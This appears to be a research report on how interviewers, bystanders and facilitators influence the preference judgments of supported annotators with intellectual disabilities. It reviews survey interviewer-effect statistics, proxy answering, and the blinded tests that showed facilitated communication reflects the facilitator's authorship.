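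Yield is the number of misleading questions that the person goes along with in the first round, and shift is the number of answers that change after the criticism. The two correspond to different risks in an annotation session. "You liked the friendly one, didn't you?" can lead an annotator to agree with the suggestion, as in yield, while "Are you sure? Have another look" can lead them to change an answer they have already given, as in shift.

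According to the theory behind the scale, people accept a suggestion when they are uncertain, trust the questioner and believe they ought to know the answer. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* explains that they can still resist, for instance by saying "don't know". That only helps if the interviewer accepts it. In the northern English study, a man looked at a picture story and said he did not know what the character should do. The interviewer pressed on, asking if the character could go and listen to another man's music, and the man said "yeah". When the interviewer then asked, "Or should he not go?", the man said, "Not go." The researcher blamed the questioning and discarded the answer.

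People with intellectual disabilities typically score high on the scale. Later research traced the high scores to poor memory for the story, and found that they fell sharply when the questions were about events that had mattered to the person. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of a suggestible character than they seem, and one researcher recommended that testers stop using the scale with this group. It would be a particularly bad way to screen annotators, since it would exclude people for forgetting a story that has nothing to do with the task.

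If the interviewer reads two long replies aloud and then asks for a choice, the annotator may have forgotten the first, and is then about as uncertain as someone who has forgotten the test story. Keeping both replies in view, or reading both again before repeating the question, removes some of that uncertainty. Some remains because an annotator who sees no difference between the replies has no preference to weigh against a hint, whereas a witness at least has an event to remember. Many of the adults in HF4ATS may have seen no difference.

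### Rephrasing without tilting the choice

Interviewers could avoid most of this by reading a script word for word. Antaki, Young and Finlay describe a dilemma in which literal delivery can be "robotic and insensitive" and tailored delivery can be invalid. A literal script can also affect the answer. If the annotator does not know what "response" means in "Which response is more helpful?", hearing the sentence again will not help him, and he may choose by position.

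Two papers support some flexibility in how questions are asked. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* suggests that strict neutrality is not always best, because children aged five to seven agreed with their parents more when the parent was present. This was perhaps because the parent clarified the questions, though the children may also have said what their parents wanted to hear. The paper recommends paraphrasing questions neutrally, using prompts that do not lead, and recording any help given. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* notes that open questions are hard for people who cannot tell what the interviewer wants from them, so some explanation is necessary.

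As a workable compromise, the interviewer can explain the task and define words in whatever way suits the annotator, but should ask the question in one of a few agreed wordings and respond the same way whichever reply the annotator chooses. The explanation must give no reason to choose either reply.

A quick way to test a new wording is to swap the two replies and check whether the question stays the same. "Which one is easier to understand?" passes this test. "Is it this one?" fails because it now points to the other reply, and "Do you want the short one or the friendly one?" fails because it gives each reply a different selling point.

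| Situation | Tilts the choice | Keeps both replies open |
|---|---|---|
| He says nothing | "This one's good, isn't it?" | "You can pick one, say they're the same, or say you don't know." |
| He does not know a word | Explaining why the sentence with that word is useful | Explaining the word, then reading both replies again |
| He says "yeah" to "Which one?" | Recording the reply read last | "Show me which one," with both cards equally close |
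| His answer is unclear | "You mean the friendly one?" | "This one, this one, or not sure?", touching each card in turn |
| He may have picked the last option | "Are you sure?" | The same question later, with the replies in the opposite order |

*Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* reports reversing the order of the options whenever a respondent might have been picking the second one out of habit. To avoid the problem in the table's second column, an interviewer has to do this after a fixed share of all answers, not only surprising ones. The paper also reports generally discarding a bare yes, no or pick from a list unless something else supported it, such as a smile or an explanation. That rule would be too severe for preference data, because most valid records are bare picks and dropping them would favor annotators who talk easily.

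The choices should include "not sure" and "the same", even though neither produces a training pair. *Offering choices to people with intellectual disabilities* (Antaki, Finlay and colleagues, 2008) found that pressure for a clear, decisive choice in residential homes sometimes produced the opposite. An interviewer who must return an A or a B for every pair will be tempted to use everything in the middle column.

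A question can pass the swap test and still favor one response. "Which one is nicer?" and "Which one is quicker to read?" both pass, but the first favors B and the second favors A. Balanced wording can't settle which question to ask, so the developer has to decide what the choice is supposed to measure. An interviewer who replaces "easier to understand" with "nicer" because it is a simpler word changes the data for every annotator who hears it.

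## How much interviewers and bystanders change answers

A recording can show an interviewer pushing someone towards an answer. To measure how much interviewers change the results of a whole survey, researchers compare the answers different interviewers collect.

### Differences between interviewers

Researchers assign people to interviewers at random where they can, which they call an interpenetrated design, and then calculate the intraclass correlation. Often written as the Greek letter rho, it compares the variation between interviewers with the variation among people who had the same interviewer:

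$$\rho = \frac{V_{between}}{V_{between} + V_{within}}$$

A small rho can still mean sizeable differences between interviewers. If half of all annotators choose the shorter reply and rho is 0.02, the share choosing it has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across interviewers. Roughly a third of interviewers would report a share below 43% or above 57%, no matter how many people each of them asked.

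Rho is the share of the variance in answers that is due to interviewers. Most published values lie between 0 and 0.05, and some reach 0.10, according to Beullens and Loosveldt (2016) in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*. They calculated rho for 48 questions in this survey, which interviewers conduct face to face across Europe every two years. The country averages were about 0.02 in Finland and Norway but over 0.20 in Bulgaria and Ukraine, and Lithuania reached 0.28 in one round.

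Interviewers in national surveys usually work near home, so some of this could reflect differences between places. But adjusting for region and population density barely lowered the high figures, and the Czech average went from 0.21 to 0.04 to 0.26 in three successive rounds. Czech towns are unlikely to have changed that much, so the way each round was run probably mattered more. *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (2005), which used an interpenetrated design in a crime survey, also found that interviewers accounted for more of the similarity in answers than areas did on most questions. Beullens and Loosveldt cite another such study that found the two effects about equal.

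Interviewers affect answers to some questions more than others, particularly sensitive and open-ended ones, according to West and Blom (2017) in *Explaining interviewer effects*, a synthesis of earlier research. Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects*, compared some 29,000 correlations from 28 countries. These correlations, called rho, measure how similar the answers collected by the same interviewer are. Rho tended to be higher for questions about attitudes, questions late in the interview, and questions with showcards, the printed lists of answers that interviewers hand over. A preference judgment made from two cards near the end of a long session has all three features. The cards may not cause the higher rho, since survey designers tend to use them for questions that are already complicated.

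*Interviewer Effects Among Older Respondents in the European Social Survey* found stronger interviewer effects among older people in 13 countries, particularly from age 71. Older respondents also misunderstood more questions and needed more clarification, which interviewers can give in different ways. Many supported annotators need even more explanation, so a rho of 0.02 may be too low for them.

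West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) report in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects* that letting interviewers clarify what a question means improved answers in a national face-to-face survey experiment. Rho, the share of variation in answers due to the interviewer, rarely rose by much, and the small increases did not cancel out the gain. The respondents came from the general population and may have needed shorter explanations than many supported annotators do, but the result favors explaining the task to someone who is lost over reading them a script.

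### What a small correlation costs

When one helper collects many answers, the helper's habits affect all of them, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of an average or a percentage:

$$deff = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of answers per helper. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

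If three helpers each collected 1,000 comparisons and rho is 0.02, the design effect is 20.98, and the 3,000 comparisons are only as informative as about 143 independent ones. If 30 helpers each collected 100, the design effect is 2.98, and the same total is as informative as about 1,007 independent comparisons. For a preference near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with three helpers and 3 with 30.

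| Rho | 3 helpers | 10 helpers | 30 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 273 | 752 | 1,508 |
| 0.02 | 143 | 430 | 1,007 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 188 | 504 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 97 | 275 |

*Independent comparisons that 3,000 recorded ones are worth*

Collecting another 3,000 comparisons with the same three helpers would raise the effective sample size only from 143 to 146, and no amount of further data could raise it above 150, the number of helpers divided by rho. More work from the same three people doesn't average out their habits, so the money would be better spent on a fourth and fifth helper.

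These figures don't account for a second kind of repetition. They are calculated as if every comparison came from a different annotator, but one person may judge 200 pairs, and someone who likes short sentences will choose them repeatedly. The data is therefore worth less than the figures suggest, because fifteen annotators cannot supply 1,007 independent opinions, however many helpers they have.

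Rho is also hard to apply to preference pairs because "Reply A" means something different in every pair. The developer first has to describe each choice by a feature that all the pairs share, such as whether the annotator chose the longer reply or the one on the right. Rho can differ a lot between features. If the replies are placed in random order, a facilitator who always touches the right-hand card last may raise rho for position but leave it unchanged for length.

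Survey researchers' rules of thumb don't carry over well either. The guideline by Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, recommends no action for a rho below 0.05 and a closer look above 0.10. It also recommends limiting each interviewer to between 10 and 50 interviews, depending on experience and training. In the last round that Beullens and Loosveldt analyzed, interviewers averaged about 15 respondents each, and at that workload a rho of 0.05 multiplies the variance by about 1.7. With 1,000 comparisons per helper, the same rho multiplies it by 51.

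A small project can't measure its own rho with any confidence. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found the estimates of rho unstable, even though most of the surveys used 30 to 40 interviewers. A project with three helpers would do better to use a range from other studies, perhaps 0.01 to 0.10, and check whether its conclusions hold at both ends. Models with a term for each helper can account for differences between helpers, but they can't make up for having so few.

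Users of survey data mostly ignore interviewer effects. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 journal articles based on the European Social Survey, and only 13 contained the word "interviewer", never in connection with these effects. Ignoring them can distort the relationships between answers as well as the margins of error. In every country they studied, relationships between pairs of answers looked stronger on average when the analysis left out who had asked the questions. Something similar could happen in preference data. If one helper nudges annotators towards short, familiar wording and another towards long, formal wording, preferences for short sentences and for familiar words will seem more closely linked than they are.

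### Influence that every interviewer shares

If all helpers shift answers in the same way, rho cannot detect it. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues call this shared effect interviewer bias, as opposed to interviewer variance, and give two examples. In one study, respondents claimed higher grades than they had earned. In another, people were more likely to say that the US federal government should do more to help African Americans when an interviewer asked them than when they answered without one.

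Few researchers study this bias, because measuring it usually requires a true answer to compare with the recorded one. They can check a student's reported grades against university records, but no record exists of which reply an annotator really prefers.

Annotation projects seem particularly exposed to bias that facilitators share. If all 30 facilitators work for a charity that produces easy-to-read leaflets, they may all look pleased when an annotator picks the simpler text, and their results will agree more closely than those of 30 strangers. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite evidence that detailed training reduces the differences between interviewers, which is a good reason to train them. But if the trainer demonstrates the task by choosing the simpler text every time, the training could lower rho and increase the bias. So the 1,007 in the example measures the result's precision, and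 the result could still be biased.

Recruiting helpers from several kinds of organization makes a shared bias less likely. It may also raise rho, because previously hidden disagreement now shows in the data.

### Other people in the room

A mother who sits in on her son's interview to keep him company may affect his answers, even though she doesn't ask the questions. *He said, she said* (Lazzari, Milewski and Passet-Wittig, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that third parties were present in 5% to 82% of interviews, depending on the survey.

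Their own study used interviews with both partners in 2,011 Australian couples. One question asked whether, based on medical advice, the couple knew of any physical or health reason that would make it difficult to have children. After each interview, the interviewer noted whether another adult had been there and how much that adult had influenced the interview.

Another adult who stayed out of the conversation made no detectable difference. But when the interviewer reported that the other adult had at least a fair amount of influence, the odds of reporting a problem were higher than in private interviews, by a factor of 2.1 for men and 1.65 for women, after adjusting for age, number of children and other differences. In preference data, a remark that multiplied the odds of choosing reply B by 2.1 would turn an even split into about 68 to 32 in favor of B.

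The bystander may not have caused all of that difference, because a partner has more reason to join in when the couple does have a fertility problem. The partner may also remind the respondent of something a doctor said. The finding about silent bystanders is encouraging for a project that cannot keep parents out of the room, but it depends on what interviewers noticed, and they may miss a mother's frown that her son sees.

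Comparing the same person's answers on different occasions avoids some of these problems. Schröder and Schmiedeberg (2020), in *Effects of Partner Presence During the Interview on Survey Responses*, did this for 3,196 German couples over nine yearly rounds. Both men and women claimed a smaller share of the housework in years when their partner was in the room. The partners' combined claims also exceeded 100% of the housework less often, so the partner's presence probably made the answers more accurate. In an older American study by Aquilino, which they describe, people reported the same amount of housework for themselves when their spouse was present but credited the spouse with two to three more hours.

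In the same German panel, parents and children described the child's behavior problems more similarly when a parent sat in on the child's interview, but this may be because families in which parents sit in agree more to begin with. When researchers followed the same families over time, a change in the parent's presence made no difference to how much parent and child agreed.

Questions about housework have factual answers, and the partner knows many of them. In research on political knowledge that Lazzari and colleagues cite, women whose well-informed partner was present likewise gave more correct answers and said "don't know" less often. A bystander cannot correct a preference this way. If an annotator says "not sure" less often with his brother beside him, the brother may have helped him make up his mind, or the annotator may have given his brother's opinion.

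Lazzari and colleagues review studies that mostly show people adjusting what they say about their opinions and feelings to whoever is listening. People express more conservative views on family life and report happier marriages when their spouse is present. Zipp and Toth found that British husbands and wives agreed more in their answers when the other spouse was there. Women who had sat through their husband's interview also adapted their own later answers to his. Annotators who call out their choices in a group could also follow one another, which is a good reason to give each of them a separate tablet, as the HF4ATS team did.

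*Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services* (Robling, Ingledew and colleagues, 2010) describes an analysis of the US General Social Survey in which the presence of others mostly had a negligible effect on answers. One exception was that people rated their health less positively when others were present. A developer therefore can't correct for bystanders by assuming they make answers more favorable and subtracting a fixed amount.

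*Interviewing elderly in nursing homes*, which draws on two studies of pain, found that residents left fewer questions unanswered when they knew the interviewer. They may have felt more at ease, or found it harder to refuse someone they would see again. A project that uses familiar staff will probably collect more complete data, but completeness is no evidence that the extra answers are the residents' own views.

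### Assisted and unassisted answers

England's Adult Social Care Survey sends questionnaires to people who receive long-term care through their local authority and asks what help they had in answering. In 2024–25, only 24.2% had no help, according to *Personal social services ASCS report, England*, while 25.0% had help from a care worker and the rest from someone inside or outside their household. Someone read the questions aloud to 47.7%, wrote down the answers for 37.0% and talked the questions through with 28.8%. For 8.2%, someone else answered without asking them the questions, although the invitation letter said the person's own views were what mattered.

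Rand and Malley (2016), in *The factors associated with care-related quality of life of adults with intellectual disabilities*, analyzed 13,642 questionnaires from two earlier years of the survey. The eight quality-of-life questions give a total from 0 to 24. Other things being equal, totals were 0.40 points higher when a care worker had helped than when none had, and 0.34 points lower when a proxy had answered. Both differences are small compared with the standard deviation of 2.87, but larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in the totals.

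| Area of life | A care worker helped | A proxy answered |
|---|---|---|
| Control over daily life | Lower | Much lower |
| Social participation | Lower | Higher |
| Occupation | No clear difference | Lower |
| Food and drink | Higher | No clear difference |
| Accommodation | Higher | Higher |
| Personal safety | Higher | Higher |
| Dignity | Higher | No clear difference |

The odds of choosing the best answer about control over daily life were about a tenth as high when a proxy answered. A developer who checked only whether help changed the average preference could miss such shifts. For example, if helpers favored long replies about health and short ones about money, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

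The dignity question asks how people's care makes them feel about themselves. The odds of a better answer were about 1.5 times as high when a care worker helped with the form. People may hesitate to criticize their care in front of someone who provides it. But people who get on well with their care workers may also be more likely to ask them for help, in which case the higher ratings would be accurate.

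In interviews carried out while the survey was being developed, Malley, Caiels and colleagues (2010) watched 12 service users answer with the person who would normally help them (*A report on the developmental studies for the National Adult Social Care*). Few of the helpers simply asked the question and wrote down the reply. More often the two discussed what the question meant and negotiated an answer, and a dominant helper with strong views could impose them. Some proxies also wrongly assumed that the person couldn't answer.

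Malley and colleagues expected proxies to add random error because each proxy approached the questions differently. The pattern that Rand and Malley later found looks more directional, but the proxies may not be the cause. People who cannot fill in a questionnaire even with help probably do have less control over daily life than people who can.

Any comparison of assisted with unassisted answers has the same problem. People get help because they differ from those who manage alone, so the gap between their answers reflects both the helper's effect and the differences that led to the help. Rand and Malley adjusted for health, anxiety, the suitability of the home and several other factors, but they had no good data on how much care each person received. Their statistical checks suggested that the analysis was missing something important, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

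*Adults with intellectual disabilities’ satisfaction regarding their hospitalization* (Gilliand, Bernier Emch and Perrenoud, 2023) is a Swiss survey of 32 people after a hospital stay. Those who could read and write filled in the questionnaire alone, those who understood well but couldn't manage the form had an investigator read it to them, and carers answered for those with little or no speech. This was a sensible way to include everyone, but it made the effect of how severe a person's disability was almost impossible to separate from the effect of how their answers were collected. People with more severe disabilities appeared more satisfied with their relationship with the nurses, and part of the reason could be that carers had answered for many of them.

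The raw gap between annotators who have help and those who work alone can point in the opposite direction from the helpers' influence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of annotators who need help would choose the shorter reply if nobody steered them, compared with 55% of those who work alone. Helpers who prefer long replies then lower the 70% by ten percentage points, to 60%. A developer who sees only the 60% and the 55% would wrongly conclude that help makes people slightly more likely to choose short replies.

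Adjusting for age and diagnosis would correct this only if those two factors captured whatever makes short replies attractive to people who need help. Comparing the same annotator's answers with and without a helper would be more convincing, as it was for the German couples. If an annotator can't answer alone, the developer can only compare one helper, or one kind of help, with another.

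## Facilitated communication and the tests of who was writing

Researchers who studied facilitated communication (FC) found a way to test a helper's influence even on people who cannot answer alone. They let the helper keep assisting but changed what the helper knew.

In facilitated communication (FC), a person who speaks little or not at all points to letters on a keyboard while a facilitator supports their hand, wrist or arm. The facilitator is supposed to steady the movement and let the person choose the letters. In almost every controlled test, however, the facilitator was choosing them, generally without realizing it.

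### From Melbourne to American schools

Rosemary Crossley, a teacher in Melbourne, developed facilitated communication in the 1970s, hoping to communicate with people who had cerebral palsy, autism or other conditions that affect speech. In *Clever Hands*, a study of the method's psychology, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) write that people who had never said a word seemed able to type meaningful sentences and even long reports.

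Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, saw facilitated communication (FC) on a visit to Melbourne and became its leading promoter in the United States. He argued that many autistic people were intelligent but could not make their bodies do what they wanted. Frontline's *Prisoners of Silence*, a 1993 television documentary, follows the staff of the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York. Three of them trained in FC and soon taught it to all three shifts. Ray Paglieri, who directed the center's autism program, began to think that many of his clients, perhaps all, had normal intelligence. By then, FC networks had spread to 38 states, and public money was paying for facilitators in schools and adult centers, according to a passage of the film quoted in NZ Skeptics' *Has FC Changed since the early 1990s?* (2025).

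FC is also called supported typing, assisted typing and facilitated communication training, so a developer may come across it in a care home where nobody uses the original term.

### Why everyday use was so convincing

In 1991, Biklen and colleagues described 22 people who typed with facilitators in natural situations. Some parents and teachers were suspicious because the writing was unexpectedly advanced and people would type only with certain partners. Biklen's team pointed to features that seemed to come from the person typing, such as unusual phrases, characteristic misspellings and facts that the facilitator supposedly did not know.

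Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, explain why this evidence doesn't settle who was writing. Odd phrases and spellings can arise when two people move one finger over small keys. Facts unknown to the facilitator would be important evidence, but Biklen's team had not controlled what the facilitators knew. For example, a classroom assistant might have heard about a child's weekend from a parent and forgotten the conversation.

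Ordinary conversation seldom exposes what a facilitator doesn't know. In a pilot for their study, Saloviita and colleagues asked children in Finland some simple questions. One boy typed, without a mistake, that he wanted to be sure people understood him correctly. All the children who used facilitated communication typed their own diagnosis and their mother's name, but only one typed their father's name and none could give their own birthday. The team had not checked which of these facts the facilitators knew, but a classroom assistant is more likely to know a pupil's diagnosis than the pupil's birthday.

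### Two pictures and one keyboard

A message-passing test controls the facilitator's knowledge. The tester shows the supported person something that the facilitator has not seen and asks the person to report it. Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published one of the first in 1993, using clients and staff from the O.D. Heck Center. Paglieri was the program director who had been so enthusiastic about FC. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, a page that reproduces summaries of FC research, gives the outline of their method:

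1. The researchers chose the 12 people in the program who communicated best through FC, and nine people who facilitated for them.
2. The person and the facilitator sat at a T-shaped screen, so that the tester could show each of them a picture the other could not see.
3. In one set of trials, only the person saw a picture of a familiar object, and then typed its name with the facilitator's support.
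4. In another set, the person typed without support.
5. In a third set, both of them saw a picture at the same time. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different, and the facilitator supported the typing as usual.
6. The researchers compared the typed words with both pictures.

Showing the person and the facilitator different pictures makes the test much more informative than showing the facilitator nothing. If the person sees a cup, the facilitator sees nothing and the pair types nonsense, the person may have been tired, nervous or unable to find the word. But if the person sees a cup, the facilitator sees a shoe and the pair types "shoe", fatigue can't explain the answer, because the person could only have learned about the shoe from the facilitator.

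When the facilitator and the person typing saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were those the facilitator had seen. Nobody named a picture correctly without the facilitator's help. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were unknowingly determining the words.

A naming test needs few trials because a person could type any of thousands of words, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. A similar test is harder to run on preference pairs because someone who guesses between two replies will be right half the time.

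### Eleven children in Finland

When one user fails a test, proponents can say that FC works for somebody else. Saloviita and colleagues therefore tried to test every regular FC user in the schools of one Finnish city. They found 11 children aged 7 to 15 at two schools who had used FC for one to three years. School staff considered six of them to have normal or superior intelligence because of what the children had typed.

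The team also tried to meet Biklen's objections to earlier tests. A speech therapist whom the children knew ran the sessions, in a familiar room for nearly all of them, and the schools chose the facilitators they considered most successful. The therapist hid the material or asked the facilitators to close their eyes while she showed it, rather than using a screen. The team accepted approximate answers and rough spellings because Biklen had suggested that some people have trouble finding an exact word on demand.

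| Task | Correct when the facilitator knew the answer | Correct when the facilitator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 93% and 83% in two rounds | 2% |
| Copying written words | 18 of 28 | 2 of 72 |
| Naming a picture | — | 0 of 34 |
| Describing a picture | — | 0 of 35 |
| All tasks | 81 of 100 | 3 of 190 |

The three successes are weak evidence. One child typed "pocketknife" for a pocketknife, but had just typed the same word for a ball. Another saw "a boy eats" and typed something like "boy boy drives", which the team counted as partly correct. The third typed "end of writing", then typed the right word, "watch", when the therapist asked him to go on. A watch was also among the objects in the naming task, so his facilitator may have had the word in mind.

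The picture descriptions show how convincingly a facilitator can fill in details. Before each picture, the facilitator saw one cue word that loosely fitted it, such as "sleeps" for a rabbit asleep in a cage. The pairs then typed phrases such as "girl sleeps" and "girl sleeps at home", and nobody mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The boy who typed fastest and never resisted his facilitator produced four faultless sentences, all based on the cue words. When he saw a turtle under a leaf, they typed that a man was reading the newspaper. The Finnish word for leaf, *lehti*, also means newspaper, so the facilitator probably took the cue to mean "newspaper".

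Some of the children could answer without FC, so it is hard to attribute their failures with FC to the tasks. Using FC kept these children from showing what they knew. One girl typed nonsense when her facilitator held her hand, but typed on her own, with ten fingers, that a teddy bear was eating honey. A boy who could write his name with a pen typed "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were closed. Another girl named the pictures aloud.

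Eight of the ten children who tried a pointing task without help correctly pointed to all ten pictures the therapist named. Only the two who could already write on their own could do the same with letters and numbers. It is hard to see how the others could have been composing sentences letter by letter.

Having facilitators close their eyes is less secure than using a screen, but peeking would have raised the number of correct answers, and almost no answers were correct. The sample was small, though it included every regular user the team could find.

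### What the reviews found

Saloviita and colleagues describe a review by Mostert (2001) of studies of facilitated communication (FC) published between 1995 and 1999. He found support for FC only in studies that did not control for what the facilitator knew, and none in controlled studies in which the facilitator did not know the answer. Results after 1999 split the same way. In one study from 2001, the controlled trials went against FC, but the researchers still claimed support from their uncontrolled clinical experience.

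Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facilitated communication for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, which deals with aids for people who have difficulty speaking. Their review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), used only experiments to judge who was writing, and reported "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control".

In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018) searched for English-language papers published since the previous review. They found 18, none of which tested authorship. Three analyzed typed messages or interviews on the assumption that the disabled person was the author, and the other 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The review therefore adds no new failed tests, but it shows that supporters kept publishing without testing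 authorship, the only kind of study that could have vindicated the method.

A few results only partly fit the general pattern. Behaviorist Book Club, a site for behavior analysts, reproduces the abstract of a study that tested seven students by varying whether the facilitator knew what activity the student had just finished. All four facilitators guided the students heavily, but one student communicated a valid message on two trials. Two trials are too few to show that FC was dependable for that student, but they are a reason to test each student and facilitator together instead of deciding from the diagnosis.

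More practice did not make the method work either. Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the training, but none of the 21 showed unexpected literacy when the researchers kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions.

### How a sincere facilitator can write without knowing it

Hundreds of facilitators have reported a strong impression that the other person was typing, and they were probably not all lying. Wegner and colleagues divide the puzzle into how the facilitator's own knowledge affects the movements and why the facilitator then credits those movements to someone else.

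In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998), Burgess and colleagues produced both effects in a laboratory. Forty college students learned FC from a commercial training video. They then facilitated for a woman who they were told was developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but who was working for the researchers. All 40 produced typing and attributed it at least partly to her, most of them entirely. Yet 89% produced answers that matched information the researchers had given them, most of which the woman did not know. Telling students about the controversy over FC made no difference.

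Wegner and colleagues separated the two parts in five experiments. The experiments used yes-no questions, so their results are more relevant to preference pairs than the results of the typing tests.

In the first experiment, 64 people at Harvard were told to answer questions at random. Some questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and others were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. They still got 82% of the easy questions right, against 54% of the hard ones, which is close to guessing. The second experiment offered some participants a chance to win $50 for the most random answers. The prize had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but those who could win it underestimated how many correct answers they had given.

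The third experiment added a partner, who was part of the research team. Nineteen students each placed two fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, and the partner rested two fingers on top of theirs. The students had to sense which key the partner wanted to press, but the partner heard no questions and so had no answers to convey. The students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. They all gave the partner some credit for the answers, 36% on average.

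In the fourth experiment, 66 students first watched a video that either promoted FC or debunked it. Believers gave the partner 41% of the credit and skeptics gave 24%, but both groups used their own knowledge to about the same extent. Warning people about facilitator influence therefore changed their beliefs about the answers more than it changed the answers.

In the fifth experiment, some of the 70 students sat near the partner without touching and tried to imagine what the partner would answer. They got 94% of the easy questions right and still gave the partner 32% of the credit, compared with 43% among students whose fingers were touching the partner's. Helpers who never hold an annotator's arm may therefore also credit the annotator with answers that are partly their own.

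The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The team told the students to answer even if they felt nothing, and a student might reasonably assume that the partner knew a triangle has three sides. The ratings also overstate the illusion a little, because zero was the lowest possible score and any doubt raised the average. But facilitators work under similar conditions. Someone expects an answer, and the facilitators usually know something relevant and have learned to treat a faint movement as meaningful.

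### Abuse allegations and other harms

Baker reports in *Facilitated Communication*, a short account of the research, that about 8% of children using FC typed that someone had sexually abused them, and that they did so only with a facilitator.

Betsy Wheaton was an autistic 16-year-old whose facilitated messages accused her father and brother. In 1992 lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to find out who had written them. Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes his test. He showed Wheaton and her facilitator pictures separately, sometimes the same and sometimes different. Every correct answer named something the facilitator had seen. Such a result means the typed accusation can't serve as evidence, but it doesn't establish that nothing happened, so investigators still need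 other evidence.

In 2015 a New Jersey jury convicted Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University, of sexually assaulting a disabled man who did not speak and whose typing she had facilitated. She maintained that he had consented through facilitated communication (FC). An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2017 because the trial judge had excluded evidence about his FC, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2018.

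People can also overlook less dramatic refusals. Four of the 11 Finnish children sometimes resisted FC by force or by spitting and kicking, while their schools and families regarded the typed text as a reliable account of the children's thoughts. An annotator who pushes the keyboard away may be refusing the session, regardless of what is typed. A developer should not accept consent given through FC, because it may be the facilitator's.

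### Letterboards held by a helper

Newer methods leave the person's arm free. In the Rapid Prompting Method, a helper holds up an alphabet board and gives frequent prompts while the person points. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed it for her autistic son Tito and brought it to the United States in 2001. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained under her, created a very similar method called Spelling to Communicate, which now has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

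Practitioners say that these methods have nothing to do with FC because nobody touches the speller. But a held board can move towards the speller's finger, and the helper's voice or posture can indicate when to stop. The New York Times reporter watched Mukhopadhyay work with Ally Betchan, a 22-year-old woman who spelled "Donna knows" and then seemed to get stuck. Mukhopadhyay sometimes tapped under the board or leaned towards a letter, and Betchan went on to spell "caring hurts". An onlooker cannot tell whether those movements encouraged her or showed her where to point.

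Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller both acknowledge that helpers can steer the answers. Mukhopadhyay said she often sees enthusiastic parents do this, but she does not tell them the words may not be their child's. Both have declined the kind of blinded test that discredited FC. According to the same article, a forthcoming systematic review found no published study that had evaluated whether the words produced through assisted spelling, the usual umbrella term for these methods, were the speller's own.

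The evidence against letterboards is weaker than the evidence against FC, because researchers tested FC many times and it failed, whereas the letterboard methods lack adequate tests. Wegner's fifth experiment shows only that people can give their own answers and credit them to someone else even without touch.

### The case for assisted spelling, and the replies

Supporters argue that a helper compensates for problems with movement. Mukhopadhyay attributes the language difficulties of people with severe autism to such problems, made worse by overwhelming sensations, and says that a partner holding the board steadies the person. Biklen made a similar argument for FC. One person had typed to him that being slowed down prevented a stream of unwanted letters. The idea is not absurd, since some people with cerebral palsy understand everything but cannot speak. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist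 at Cambridge, considers it an open question whether autistic people who do not speak have impaired language or trouble turning a thought into a movement.

A movement problem could explain why someone needs support to type, but not why they would type the name of a picture that only the facilitator has seen. Critics also ask how people who never had reading lessons learned to spell. Biklen answered that they picked it up from classroom labels and television shows such as Sesame Street, as he thought most children do. This might explain one unusually gifted child more easily than whole programs of fluent spellers.

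Supporters also object that the tests are unnatural and cause anxiety, and that it is disrespectful to make disabled people prove that their words are their own. Elizabeth Bonker, an autistic woman who types on a keyboard that her mother holds, told the reporter for KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (2026) that she could type without her mother in some settings, but not in interviews with strangers. Her explanation is somewhat plausible, because many people perform worse in front of strangers.

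Anxiety should have lowered scores throughout the Finnish sessions, but with the same therapist and the same kinds of tasks, the pairs got 81% right when the facilitators knew the answer and under 2% when they did not. Testers can reduce the indignity of being tested by letting people practice, stopping when they want to, and asking about things that interest them. Woolgar's decision to run her own blinded tests suggests that someone can sympathize with spellers and still test rigorously.

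Another argument is moral. Vosseller says that society should "presume competence" in people who do not speak, and recalls that others once dismissed deaf people as cognitively impaired. Underestimating someone can deprive them of an education and any say over their life. *Why Wouldn't You Try It?* (2026), a post on the blog of the autistic-run Autistic Self Advocacy Network, answers the critics' warning by arguing that the real danger lies in *not* believing in spelling.

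Presuming competence is a good rule for deciding whether to talk to someone directly, offer them books or invite them to annotate, but it doesn't show who chose a particular letter. If they do have opinions of their own, recording a helper's opinion under their name is especially unfair to them. Amy Lutz, a historian whose son speaks very little, told KFF Health News that spelling turns people like him into puppets and replaces education that works.

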